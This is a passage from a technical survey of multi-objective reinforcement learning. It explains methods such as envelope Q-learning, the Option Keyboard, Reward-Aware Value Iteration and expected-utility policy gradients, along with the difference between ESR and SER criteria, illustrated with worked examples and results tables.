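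The diverse memory reduced every method's regret when the weights changed abruptly. When they changed gradually, it made little difference to the weight-conditioned network, probably because the ordinary memory was already varied enough. Separate networks did badly under gradual changes because none had time to learn before the weights changed again. Under abrupt changes they eventually caught up. With the diverse memory, their regret over the last 250,000 steps was 0.063, against 0.068 for the single weight-conditioned network, whose main advantage in that test was that it learned faster.

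Keeping the objectives separate in the output also helped. Under abrupt changes, a network that took the weights as an input but produced only one score per action had a regret of 0.338 with the ordinary memory, compared with 0.288 for the vector version trained on random past weights. *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration* gives a statistical reason for this design. Combining past outcomes with weights chosen later can make learning unreliable, so its method keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines them only when someone supplies the weights.

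### Sharing what the agent learns across weights

A small change in the weights changes every policy's score only slightly, so the best achievable score also changes only slightly. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) exploits the resulting overlap in the data that an agent needs for nearby weight vectors. However, the best policy can change abruptly, as in Lu and colleagues' problem when the first weight passes 0.5.

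Several methods use what the agent has learned for one weight vector to improve its behaviour for another. Envelope Q-learning changes the target in Abels and colleagues' rule. It searches over other weight vectors as well as actions:

$$(a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a';\mathbf{w}'), \qquad \mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{r}+\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*;\mathbf{w}^*).$$

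If the agent finds a good route while training with weights $\mathbf{w}'$, and the route is also good under $\mathbf{w}$, the target for $\mathbf{w}$ reflects it immediately.

PD-MORL also favours actions whose predicted return vector points in the direction that suits the weights. It first solves the problem for a few weight vectors, then uses the results to estimate the right direction for the rest. The weight vector itself does not give this direction, because a weight of 0.9 on speed does not mean that the user wants nine times as much speed as anything else.

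Generalised policy improvement works with a set $\Pi$ of stored policies and combines them when the agent acts:

$$\pi(s,\mathbf{w}) = \arg\max_a\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

For each action, the agent estimates the return from taking that action once and then following each stored policy. It picks the action with the highest estimate. It repeats this comparison in every state, so it may switch between stored policies during a run. If the Q-values are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state.

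The combined policy may still fall short of the optimum for new weights. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, restate a bound on the shortfall when each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $\mathbf{w}_i$:

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(r_{\max}\,\min_i\|\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_i\| + \varepsilon\Big).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the length of the longest reward vector and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated Q-values. If $\gamma = 0.9$, $r_{\max} = 1$, the estimates are exact and the nearest stored weights are 0.1 away, the agent loses at most 2 units of return, and no return can exceed 10. The guarantee is loose, but it shows why an agent needs stored policies spread across the weights that users are likely to choose.

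### A higher-level policy that chooses the weights

Generalised policy improvement always scores actions with the user's weights. The Option Keyboard, the earlier example of changing weights that serve a fixed goal, adds a higher-level policy $\omega$, which can replace them with different weights in each state:

$$\pi(s,\mathbf{w}) = \arg\max_a\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \omega(s,\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

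In a driving simulation by Alegre and colleagues, the goal was to drive fast and keep to the right-hand lane. While that lane was occupied, the higher-level policy chose weights that made the car accelerate. After ten steps it switched to weights that moved the car to the right, and later switched back to accelerating. The user's weights stayed the same throughout.

Alegre and colleagues' algorithm stores a new policy only if the Option Keyboard cannot yet behave optimally for some weight vector. They prove that the final set lets it behave optimally for every weighted sum of the objectives, and that this set is no larger than the smallest set containing an optimal policy for each weight vector. The proof assumes that every round of training finds an optimal policy, which is not certain with neural networks. In Minecart, two or three stored policies were enough for nearly optimal results.

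For nonlinear rewards, Alegre and colleagues prove that the Option Keyboard can represent the optimal policy if the action that policy takes in each state is also optimal for some fixed weight vector, which can differ between states. The robot taxi in the previous section meets this condition if its state includes the time left. No single weight vector makes the taxi choose one ride in each neighbourhood, but weights of (1, 0) on the first step make it give a ride in A, and weights of (0, 1) on the other two steps make it drive to B and give a ride there.

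Alegre and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to collect every item of one kind before touching any of the other. The agent had learned policies only for weighted sums, but it solved the task by training a new higher-level policy that used them. An earlier method of the same type also succeeded, though more slowly. A standard agent trained from scratch failed.

The condition excludes some tasks, including some whose reward is a weighted sum with state-dependent weights. A counterexample like the one in Alegre and colleagues' proof has four destinations, with reward vectors (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The weights are (1, 1) at the destination with reward vector (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at the others. The scores are then 0, −3, −3 and 2, so the agent should go to the last destination. But the Option Keyboard has to compare all four destinations using the weights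 it picks at the starting point. Since (1, 1) is the average of the other three vectors, its score under any single weight vector is the average of their scores, so it can never be the unique best choice.

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot* (2026) describes a similar two-level design for a four-legged robot that carries loose, stacked loads. The lower-level policy takes weights as an input and stops learning after the first phase of training. A "weight adjuster" then learns to choose weights from the robot's current condition. To avoid unstable switching, it updates the weights less often than the robot acts and is penalized for changing them sharply. The penalty is larger when the robot is stable and smaller when its posture or commands are changing fast.

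### Testing whether agents follow their weights

An agent may receive a user's weights and largely ignore them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual measures miss this problem. Expected utility, for example, takes all the return vectors an agent has produced, finds the best one for each possible weight vector and averages the scores. An agent that earns (1, 9) when the user asks for the first objective and (9, 1) when the user asks for the second would score as well as an agent that did the reverse, because the measure ignores which weights led to which return.

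De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained a weight-conditioned agent on three video games and compared it with an ordinary agent that never received the weights. The ordinary agent had higher expected utility in two of the games, possibly because it played better, but a user could not control it by changing the weights.

They therefore propose measuring controllability, which is how well changing the weights changes behaviour in the intended way. They ran the weight-conditioned agent with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A value of 1 means a higher weight always went with a higher return, 0 means there was no such relationship, and −1 means a higher weight always went with a lower return.

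| Game | Rank correlation between weight and return |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Combinations 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | Food −0.16, corpses −0.66, death 0.96 |
| Team battle game | Death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |

An agent can behave correctly and still have a correlation below 1. In Minecart, for instance, many weight vectors share a best policy, so moving between them should not change the agent's behaviour. With three objectives, the return on one also depends on how the user divides the remaining weight between the other two. But an agent that maximised its weighted sum would earn the most from corpses when they had all the weight, so a correlation of −0.66 is hard to explain without some failure of learning. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the reward design, the training or the game could be responsible.

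*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows that training for the best average result over all weights can favour a different policy from training for the worst-case weights. An agent with a good average may therefore serve some users badly. A single network that comes close to the optimum for every weight vector also comes close to the best worst-case result.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues also changed the weights during a game of Tetris. They gave equal weight to combinations and to dropping pieces quickly for the first 500 steps, then moved all the weight to rotation. After a short delay, the agent began to rotate pieces much more often, without retraining. This shows that the agent can follow a change once it happens, which is easier than preparing for one.

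### Planning for weights that will change

The target in Abels and colleagues' rule uses the same $\mathbf{w}$ for the next state as for the current one, so the agent plans as if the weights will never change. This is fine if the weights change only between runs, but it can lead to poor actions if they change during one.

Suppose a household robot has enough battery for one job. It can clean the kitchen today and earn (3, 0), or save the battery for the garden tomorrow and earn (0, 5). The weights are (1, 0) today and will be (0, 1) tomorrow.

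| Plan | Score if today's weights were permanent | Score with the actual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen today | 3 | 3 |
| Work in the garden tomorrow | 0 | 5 |

The robot earns 3 units by cleaning the kitchen, but then has no battery left to earn the 5 units that would have counted the next day.

This calculation weights each reward by the weights that apply when the robot receives it, so the goal is to maximise $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{R}_t]$. This is clearly right if the weights are prices, because ore sold tomorrow fetches tomorrow's price. It is less clearly right if the weights are a user's preferences that will change. Someone who asks for a clean kitchen today may not want the robot to refuse because it predicts a different request tomorrow.

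If the agent should plan for the change, what it needs to know depends on what drives the weights. The simplest case, as with pollution near schools, is a weight vector $\mathbf{w}(s)$ that depends only on the state. The weighted sum is then an ordinary reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbf{w}(s)\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a),$$

and the agent needs no extra memory. But it has to learn from $\tilde r$ itself. Passing $\mathbf{w}(s)$ to a weight-conditioned policy at each step would bring back the robot's mistake, because the policy would assume that the weights in the current state apply everywhere.

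State-dependent weights can express far more than the name suggests. Alegre and colleagues show that if rewards depend only on the state and no state has a reward vector of all zeros, some choice of $\mathbf{w}(s)$ reproduces any scalar reward function. (Some of the weights may have to be negative.)

If the weights follow a known schedule, such as an electricity price that rises every evening, the agent needs a clock. The value of being in state $s$ at time $t$ is

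$$V_t(s) = \max_a\Big[\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big],$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each next state. The calculation uses $\mathbf{w}_t$ now and $\mathbf{w}_{t+1}$ at the next step, so the robot would save its battery.

An agent with a clock can still do worse if it plans with the wrong future weights, as an experiment on discounting in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) illustrates. The weights there apply to rewards at different times, not to different objectives. Both agents had a clock, but only one planned with the correct future weights. That agent had the higher average return in 33 of 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game.

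If the weights change at random, the agent needs to know the current weights and how likely each change is. Let $K(\mathbf{w}'\mid\mathbf{w})$ be the probability that the weights move from $\mathbf{w}$ to $\mathbf{w}'$ in one step. Then

$$V(s,\mathbf{w}) = \max_a\Big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s',\,\mathbf{w}'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,K(\mathbf{w}'\mid\mathbf{w})\,V(s',\mathbf{w}')\Big].$$

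*Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa, 2023) combines states and weights into one larger state and treats fixed weights as a limiting case. The current weights are enough to predict the next change only if they contain everything relevant to it. If a weight depends on a price with momentum, for example, the agent also needs to know recent prices.

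Now suppose the robot's weights will switch to the garden with probability $p$ and otherwise stay the same. Saving the battery is worth $5p$ on average, so it is better than cleaning the kitchen if $p$ is above 0.6. A standard weight-conditioned agent acts as if $p$ were zero.

Planning with the average of tomorrow's possible weights is also a mistake. Let $p = 0.5$, and give the robot a third option: save its battery today, see tomorrow's weights, and then choose between two smaller jobs worth (4, 0) and (0, 4). This option is worth 4 under either set of weights, which is more than cleaning the kitchen today. With average weights of (0.5, 0.5), however, each smaller job appears to be worth only 2, so the robot would clean the kitchen for 3. The equation above avoids this error because it accounts for the agent choosing again after each change.

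A designer may have no reliable estimate of $K$, and if the agent's actions can affect the weights, $K$ depends on those actions too. To prepare the agent for unfavourable changes, *Time-Consistent Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via a Bellman–Isaacs Weight-Adversary Recursion* trains it against an adversary that can adjust the weights at every step but is penalised for abrupt changes. In tests against separately trained adversaries, the resulting policies handled changing weights better than standard weight-conditioned policies did.

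## Judging each outcome: weights that depend on reward already received

Prices and user instructions change the weights from outside the run. Under ESR, the reward the agent has already collected changes them too, because it affects what is worth collecting next.

The standard argument for ESR uses a patient who undergoes a treatment once. Suppose doctors score disease control and preserved organ function, and the patient's utility is the product of the two scores, because neither is worth much without the other. One treatment always gives (3,3). Another gives (10,0) or (0,10) with equal probability. The second treatment has the better average, (5,5), so it scores higher under SER, 25 to 9. But everyone who takes it gets a product of 0, so the first treatment scores higher under ESR, 9 to 0. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes,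 Reymond and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about a wind farm that a government will build only once. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) adds the examples of rescue robots and public spending that nobody can recover.

A doctor choosing the second month's dose needs to know how the first month went, because a patient whose disease is under control but whose kidneys are failing needs different treatment from one whose kidneys are healthy but whose disease is not under control. Similarly, an agent planning under ESR needs to know what rewards it has already received, which the standard planning equation leaves out.

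### Why Bellman's equation fails

For a single reward, Bellman's equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

It lets the agent ignore the past, because past reward adds the same amount to every option and so cannot change their order.

With a nonlinear utility function, the reward already received can reverse the ranking of two possible futures. In an example by Peng and colleagues, utility is the product of two objectives, and the agent can choose a future worth (1,1) or (10,0).

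| Accrued reward | Final product if the future is (1,1) | Final product if the future is (10,0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 × 0 = 0 |
| (0,10) | 1 × 11 = 11 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

An agent that scored only future rewards would choose (1,1) in both rows. In the second row, it would end up with 11 when it could have had 100.

The marginal weights explain part of this. The gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, so at (0,10) another unit of the first objective is worth 10 and another unit of the second is worth nothing. But at (0,0) both marginal weights are zero, even though (1,1) is better than (0,0). The agent therefore can't rely on its current marginal weights alone and has to work out what totals each choice will lead to by the end of the run.

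Accrued reward can also make an agent more willing to gamble. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues mention investment bankers before the 2008 crash, whose salaries were safe but whose bonuses depended on their returns. A banker who was already losing money could still earn a bonus only by taking increasing risks.

### A recursion that works

Peng and colleagues repair the equation by adding accrued reward and time left to the state. If two runs reach the same state $s$ with the same accrued reward $\mathbf{A}$ and the same number of steps left, $n$, then the same future actions lead to the same final totals with the same probabilities, however the runs got there. The best achievable score therefore depends only on $s$, $\mathbf{A}$ and $n$, and can be written as $V_n(s,\mathbf{A})$.

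When no steps are left, the run is over and its score is $V_0(s,\mathbf{A}) = u(\mathbf{A})$. With $n$ steps left out of $T$,

$$V_n(s,\mathbf{A}) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; V_{n-1}\big(s',\ \mathbf{A} + \gamma^{T-n}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a)\big).$$

The agent adds each new reward to the accrued total instead of keeping it as a separate term, and applies $u$ only once, at the end. The recursion is valid for any $u$, however curved, because the expected final score equals the expected final score from each possible next state, averaged over those states.

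The earlier robot taxi example shows why the agent also needs to know the time. Suppose the taxi is in neighbourhood A, has given one ride there and none in B, and is meant to maximise the product of the two totals.

| Steps left | Best final total if it gives another ride in A now | Best final total if it drives to B now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3,0), with product 0 | (1,1), with product 1 |
| 4 | (2,2), with product 4 | (1,3), with product 3 |

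At the same location and with the same tally of rides, the agent should leave at once if two steps remain, but take another passenger first if four remain.

### Reward-Aware Value Iteration

The recursion can require an enormous table. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an agent that earns 0 or 1 at each step has more than a million possible totals after 20 steps. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), reduces the number by rounding. It works backwards from the end of the run:

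1. Choose a grid spacing $\alpha$ and keep only accrued totals that are multiples of $\alpha$ on every objective.
2. For zero steps left, fill in $u(\mathbf{A})$ at every grid point.
3. For one step left, go through every state and grid point. For each action, add the reward to the total, round the result down to the grid, and look up the values for zero steps left. Record the best action and its value.
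4. Repeat for two steps left, then three, up to $T$.

During a run, the agent looks up its state, its rounded total and the time left, and takes the action recorded for that combination. Entries with the same number of steps left do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can calculate them in parallel. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a graphics processor was about 560 times faster than an ordinary processor.

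Each rounding loses less than $\alpha$ on each objective, so with $d$ objectives and $T$ steps, the recorded total is off by less than $Td\alpha$. Suppose $u$ changes by less than $\varepsilon$ whenever two totals differ by less than $\delta$. Peng and colleagues prove that a spacing of $\alpha = \delta/(Td)$ then gives a policy that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

This guarantee requires a smooth utility function. If a commuter's utility drops sharply at nine o'clock, a tiny rounding error can make a late arrival count as on time. The proof also assumes that each action in a given state always earns the same reward, although the next state can be random.

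Peng and colleagues give the running time as proportional to

$$|S|^2\,|A|\,\Big(\frac{T}{\alpha}\Big)^{d},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The number of objectives is in the exponent, so each additional objective multiplies the work by $T/\alpha$. For one smooth utility function, the sum of $\ln(x_i+1)$, they set $\delta = \varepsilon/d$. With two objectives, 100 steps and a permitted error of 0.1, that means a spacing of 0.00025 and a grid of about 160 billion points. A spacing of 1 needs only about 10,000 points for two objectives, but about 10 billion for five (although an agent may be able to reach only a small fraction of them).

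RAVI also requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, Peng and colleagues combine RAVI with a procedure that tries the least-used action in unfamiliar states until it has reliable statistics, then plans with those statistics. The time this takes also grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

### Taxis and scavengers

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on two 15-by-15 grids, with 10 random seeds per setting. In the first, a taxi has 100 steps to serve two to five queues of passengers. It can carry one passenger at a time, and each queue is a separate objective. In the second, an agent has 20 steps to collect six resources while avoiding enemies, which occupy a third of the cells.

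They compared RAVI with four other methods. Linear weighting gives every objective the same fixed weight. Two rotation methods learn or plan the best policy for each objective separately, then follow each policy for an equal share of time. Welfare Q-learning adds the reward already received to an estimate of the average future return for each objective, and scores the sum.

The table shows some of the average scores. Here the Nash score is the geometric mean, which is the $d$-th root of the product of the $d$ totals. The power mean is $\big(\tfrac1d\sum_i x_i^p\big)^{1/p}$. It equals the ordinary average at $p=1$, approaches the Nash score as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as $p$ becomes very negative.

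| Task and utility function | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Rotation, learned | Rotation, planned | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 2 queues, Nash | 7.555 | 5.343 | 5.136 | 6.406 | 0 |
| Taxi, 5 queues, Nash | 2.308 | 1.181 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi, 5 queues, power mean with $p=0.9$ | 3.289 | 2.879 | 1.220 | 1.761 | 2.844 |
| Taxi, 2 queues, minimum | 3.000 | 0.387 | 3.483 | 4.065 | 0 |
| Taxi, 3 queues, minimum | 2.000 | 0.094 | 2.030 | 1.660 | 0 |
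| Taxi, 3 queues, power mean with $p=0.001$ | 3.307 | 3.306 | 3.118 | 3.462 | 0 |
| Scavenger, damage threshold | 3.400 | 1.444 | 0.900 | 0.845 | 1.200 |

RAVI had the highest average in 19 of the 22 settings. Linear weighting scored 0 on every taxi test except those with $p = 0.9$, where the utility function is almost an ordinary average. Rotation did fairly well with two queues, but with five it scored 0 under the Nash measure, because a fixed share of the time was not enough to serve every queue.

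In the scavenger row, the score is the number of resources minus $(D-2)^3$ once the damage $D$ exceeds 2. The marginal weight on damage is zero up to $D=2$, 3 at $D=3$, and 12 at $D=4$. An agent that remembers its damage can take a shortcut past an enemy early on and become more careful as damage accumulates.

RAVI lost in three settings, two of which used the minimum. The problem seems to lie in its calculation, and the losses probably don't mean that rotation is a better strategy. With two queues and $p=-10$, which is close to the minimum, RAVI scored 5.279. That is exactly the score for totals of 5 and 6, whose minimum is 5. If the maps were the same, the policy RAVI found for $p=-10$ would therefore have beaten every tested method on the minimum. Similarly, RAVI's Nash score with three queues was 4.996. A policy that good should also score about 5 with $p=0.001$, but RAVI scored only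 3.307. One possible cause is that the experiments used a spacing of 1, far coarser than the guarantee requires.

The comparison also favoured RAVI in that it started with a full model of the environment, while three of the four other methods had to learn by trial and error. Peng and colleagues did, however, tune them and let them converge. Moves and rewards in both tasks were deterministic, so the tests provide little evidence of how well RAVI handles randomness.

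### Paying for each change in utility

RAVI scores a run only when it ends, which suits a planner that can work backwards. An agent that learns from experience would have to discover which of 100 actions produced the final score. The alternative is the reward from the earlier section on fixed weights, which gives the agent $u(\mathbf{A}+\mathbf{r}) - u(\mathbf{A})$ at each step. These rewards form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate terms cancel and leave the final utility minus the initial utility. In the example by Peng and colleagues, the two futures give total rewards of 1 and 0 if the agent has nothing, but 11 and 100 if it has (0,10). An ordinary algorithm that maximises these rewards chooses correctly in both cases.

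When $\mathbf{r}$ is small, the increase in utility is approximately $\nabla u(\mathbf{A})\cdot\mathbf{r}$, so the agent maximises a sum of rewards weighted by the marginal weights at its current total. In Kim and colleagues' taxi task, for example, the ESR policy switches to the second group of passengers after serving the first group three times.

If $u$ is a logarithm, $u(\mathbf{0})$ is undefined, so Kim and colleagues give a scalar reward of $u(\mathbf{r})$ at the first step and start subtracting at the second. Discounting must apply to the accrued total, as in Peng and colleagues' recursion, because discounting the scalar rewards would stop their terms from cancelling. These rewards may also come late, as when the robot taxi received none for its first ride in A.

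Kim and colleagues use this reward to learn from recorded data without further experiments. After adding accrued reward and time to the state, they can apply an existing offline algorithm with minor changes. The data must then cover combinations of state and accrued reward. A taxi company's records might include every street corner but no case in which a driver reached the station after serving only one neighbourhood. Their own method keeps the new policy close to the data, so gaps in the data limit what the agent can achieve but do not make it rely on estimates the data can't support.

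Marginal weights can also favour the objective that is ahead. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned separate rewards for moving in two perpendicular directions. They scored each direction's total $x$ as $e^{x/50}$, so its marginal weight rose as the total grew. A policy that specialised in one direction scored 1,222, compared with 689 for a policy with equal linear weights. The offline learner with the transformed reward also specialised.

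A two-legged robot was rewarded for distance relative to energy use within each run. When most of the emphasis was on saving energy, the robot adopted a crouched gait and fell in 21.3% of runs. Adding a penalty that grew steeply as the run's total reward for staying upright approached a minimum level reduced falls to 1.7% of runs.

The shape of the curve matters even more when each objective represents a person. In Mertens and colleagues' staff rota, the scheduler under ESR has to track each worker's toxic dose so far that month. The utility function for each worker is S-shaped and steepest at a dose of 400, so an extra unit of exposure counts about a hundred times as much for a worker at 400 as for one at 100 or 700. Once somebody has passed 700, the schedule scores better if that person does the remaining dangerous jobs instead of a colleague near 400. Few people would accept this as a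 rule for dividing up the work, even if the curve describes the toxin accurately.

### Learning from sampled runs

When the state space is too large for a table, an agent can learn from sampled runs. The first method of this kind for ESR was Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), which Roijers and colleagues introduced in 2018. A neural network $\pi$ takes the state, accrued reward and time as inputs and gives the probability of each action. After each run, the algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

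$$-\sum_t u\big(\mathbf{A}_t+\mathbf{F}_t\big)\,\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t,\mathbf{A}_t,t),$$

where $\mathbf{F}_t$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end. Actions from runs with high utility thereby become more likely.

EUPG does not need a model of the environment or a grid of totals. However, $\mathbf{A}_t+\mathbf{F}_t$ is the return of the whole run for every $t$. A poor action in a successful run therefore gets as much credit as the good ones, and the algorithm needs many runs to tell them apart. It also cannot learn from a run until the run is over.

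Reymond and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with an actor-critic method, which trains one network to act (the actor) and another to predict what will follow (the critic). Their critic predicts the probability of each possible future return vector. The algorithm adds the accrued reward to each vector, applies $u$, and averages the results, so it can evaluate an action in the middle of a run.

The average future return would not be enough to calculate expected utility. Suppose the future return is (10,0) or (0,10) with equal probability, $u$ is the product of the two total returns, and the agent has already accrued (0,10). The final product will be 100 or 0, so the expected utility is 50. Adding the average future return, (5,5), to the accrued reward would give (5,15), whose product is 75. If the agent has accrued nothing, the expected utility is 0, but using the average would give 25.

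Chouaki and colleagues tested several algorithms on a problem with the same payoffs as the two treatments at the start of this section. Welfare Q-learning failed, as expected for a method that keeps only averages. EUPG, the actor-critic and their own algorithm, MO-CDQN, solved the problem.

MO-CDQN also predicts a distribution of return vectors, but it has no separate actor and chooses actions directly from the estimated utilities of those vectors. Because the predictions are vectors, the same experience can train agents with different utility functions. Chouaki and colleagues shared experience in this way to train five agents at once on a task of walking down a branching tree to collect a reward at the end. The five agents shared 500,000 steps, while EUPG and the actor-critic each had a million.

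| Utility function | MO-CDQN, five agents together | Actor-critic | EUPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two objectives | 0.852 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| Smaller of the two objectives | 0.481 | 0.285 | 0.471 |
| Product | 0.360 | 0.135 | 0.296 |

The shared agents did better on the minimum and the product, and worse on the maximum. But the tree gives no reward until the last step, so accrued reward is always zero when the agent makes a decision. The experiment is therefore evidence about how fast the agents learn, not about whether they can adapt to reward they have already received.

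Predicting whole distributions takes a lot of computation. An algorithm that distinguishes 51 values per objective, a common choice for a single reward, needs 2,601 probabilities for two objectives and 132,651 for three. This is the same exponential growth as in RAVI, and Chouaki and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can compete with EUPG only when there are few objectives. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) addresses growth in the number of possible actions instead, combining Reymond and colleagues' critic with an actor designed for problems where that number is very large. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) criticizes both EUPG and Reymond and colleagues' method for high variance, inefficient learning and too many settings to tune.

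### Searching ahead before each action

If the agent has a simulator, it can simulate possible futures before it acts. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search for this, which builds a tree of possible actions and their results. From the edge of the tree, the algorithm plays random actions until the simulated run ends. It adds the simulated future rewards to the reward already received in the real run, applies $u$ to the total to get a score, and uses that score to update every action on the path. After a set number of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average score.

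Their second version, distributional Monte Carlo tree search, keeps many slightly different estimates of each action's expected utility. For each simulation, it picks one estimate per action at random and follows the action whose estimate is highest. The spread of the estimates represents the algorithm's uncertainty, so it continues to try actions that might turn out to be better. (This is a distribution of estimates of the average score, unlike the distribution of returns that Reymond and colleagues' critic predicts.)

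They tested both versions on Fishwood, a task that Roijers and colleagues designed for ESR. In each of 13 steps, the agent is either at a river, where it catches a fish with probability 0.25, or in a wood, where it finds a piece of wood with probability 0.65. Cooking a fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is

$$u = \min\big(\text{fish},\ \lfloor \text{wood}/2\rfloor\big),$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent with two pieces of wood, no fish and five steps left should go to the river, but an agent with a fish and no wood should not.

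Both tree searches scored higher than EUPG, and the distributional version scored highest. C51, a well-known algorithm for single rewards, did not learn a consistent policy. It received the utility of each step's reward, which was always 0 because no single step provides both a fish and two pieces of wood. In effect, Hayes, Reymond and colleagues trained C51 under the RSR criterion on a task that needs ESR.

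Their other test was to supply a city with power for 24 hours while limiting cost, emissions and breaches of the generators' limits. A storm made a wind turbine's output unpredictable from the sixteenth hour. The distributional search reached the highest average utility, $-1.54\times10^{21}$, followed by EUPG with $-1.75\times10^{21}$ and the simpler search with $-1.80\times10^{21}$. Both searches learned faster than EUPG. All results were averages over 10 runs.

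### When the utility function is still unknown

All of these methods require $u$ during learning or planning, but sometimes nobody knows it. In their paper on ESR dominance, Hayes and colleagues imagine a town that depends on solar power and must choose between building a gas plant and installing batteries. If the council has not decided how to trade emissions against reliability, an algorithm can only give it a shortlist of options.

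Under SER, the shortlist is the Pareto front of average returns. Under ESR, this can exclude the option that somebody would want most. Hayes and colleagues compare two lotteries:

| Lottery | Possible returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−20,1) or (20,3), with equal probability | (0,2) |
| Second | (0,2) with probability 0.9, (5,2) with probability 0.1 | (0.5,2) |

On average, the second lottery Pareto dominates the first. But a user who needs at least 10 on the first objective has a 50% chance of getting it from the first lottery and no chance from the second. The averages don't include these probabilities, so the algorithm has to keep the full distribution of returns until it is given $u$.

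Hayes and colleagues therefore compare distributions. Let $F_X(\mathbf{v})$ be the probability that option $X$ returns no more than $v_1$ on the first objective and no more than $v_2$ on the second. $X$ ESR-dominates $Y$ if

$$F_X(\mathbf{v}) \le F_Y(\mathbf{v})\ \text{ for every } \mathbf{v}, \quad\text{and}\quad F_X(\mathbf{v}) < F_Y(\mathbf{v})\ \text{ for some } \mathbf{v}.$$

In other words, $X$ is never more likely than $Y$ to fall short on both objectives, whatever the two levels are. Neither lottery dominates the other, because the probabilities are 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second at (−20,1), but 0.5 and 0.9 at (0,2). Both lotteries therefore belong to what Hayes and colleagues call the ESR set, the options that no other option dominates. Their algorithm learned this set in problems with a single decision. According to Chouaki and colleagues, later methods extended the approach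 to sequences of decisions, but only for discrete states and actions.

The shortlist is not safe for every utility function. Hayes and colleagues describe ESR dominance as valid for all increasing utility functions, but their proof for two objectives also assumes that

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} \le 0,$$

which means that more of one objective never makes the other more valuable. The sum of logarithms satisfies this condition, but the Nash product does not, since its second derivative is 1.

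A small example shows that the condition matters. Option $X$ returns (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability, and option $Y$ returns (0,0) or (1,1) with equal probability. At (0,0), $F_X$ is 0 and $F_Y$ is 0.5, and at every other point $F_X$ is no higher than $F_Y$, so $X$ dominates $Y$. Yet the expected product is 0 for $X$ and 0.5 for $Y$, and so is the expected minimum. If the two objectives are the returns of two people, the rule would remove $Y$, the only option under which both can receive something in the same outcome.

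## Judging the long-run average: weights as gradients and as constraint prices

The case for ESR is strongest when an outcome happens only once. A taxi that works every night produces many outcomes, and its passengers may care mainly about the service they get over a year. SER suits such cases because it scores the average outcome.

It doesn't take many runs for the average to matter. Consider again the coin toss between (9,1) and (1,9), and score it by the product of the two average returns over $N$ runs. The expected score is $25 - 16/N$, which is 9 for one run, 17 for two and 24.84 for a hundred. The balanced action, (4,4), always scores 16, so the coin toss is already better with two runs. (If one takes logarithms before averaging the scores, it needs three.)

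The AETDICE paper by Kim and colleagues shows the same difference in a taxi task with two groups of passengers. The ESR policy served both groups in every run. The SER policy served only the first group in some runs and only the second in others, so its service was balanced only on average. In a navigation task with three goals, the SER policy had higher average returns than the ESR policy, but its returns varied much more between runs. The paper also defines a family of objectives between ESR and SER, with a parameter that sets how much of the balancing must happen within each run.

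### The weights behind an optimal average

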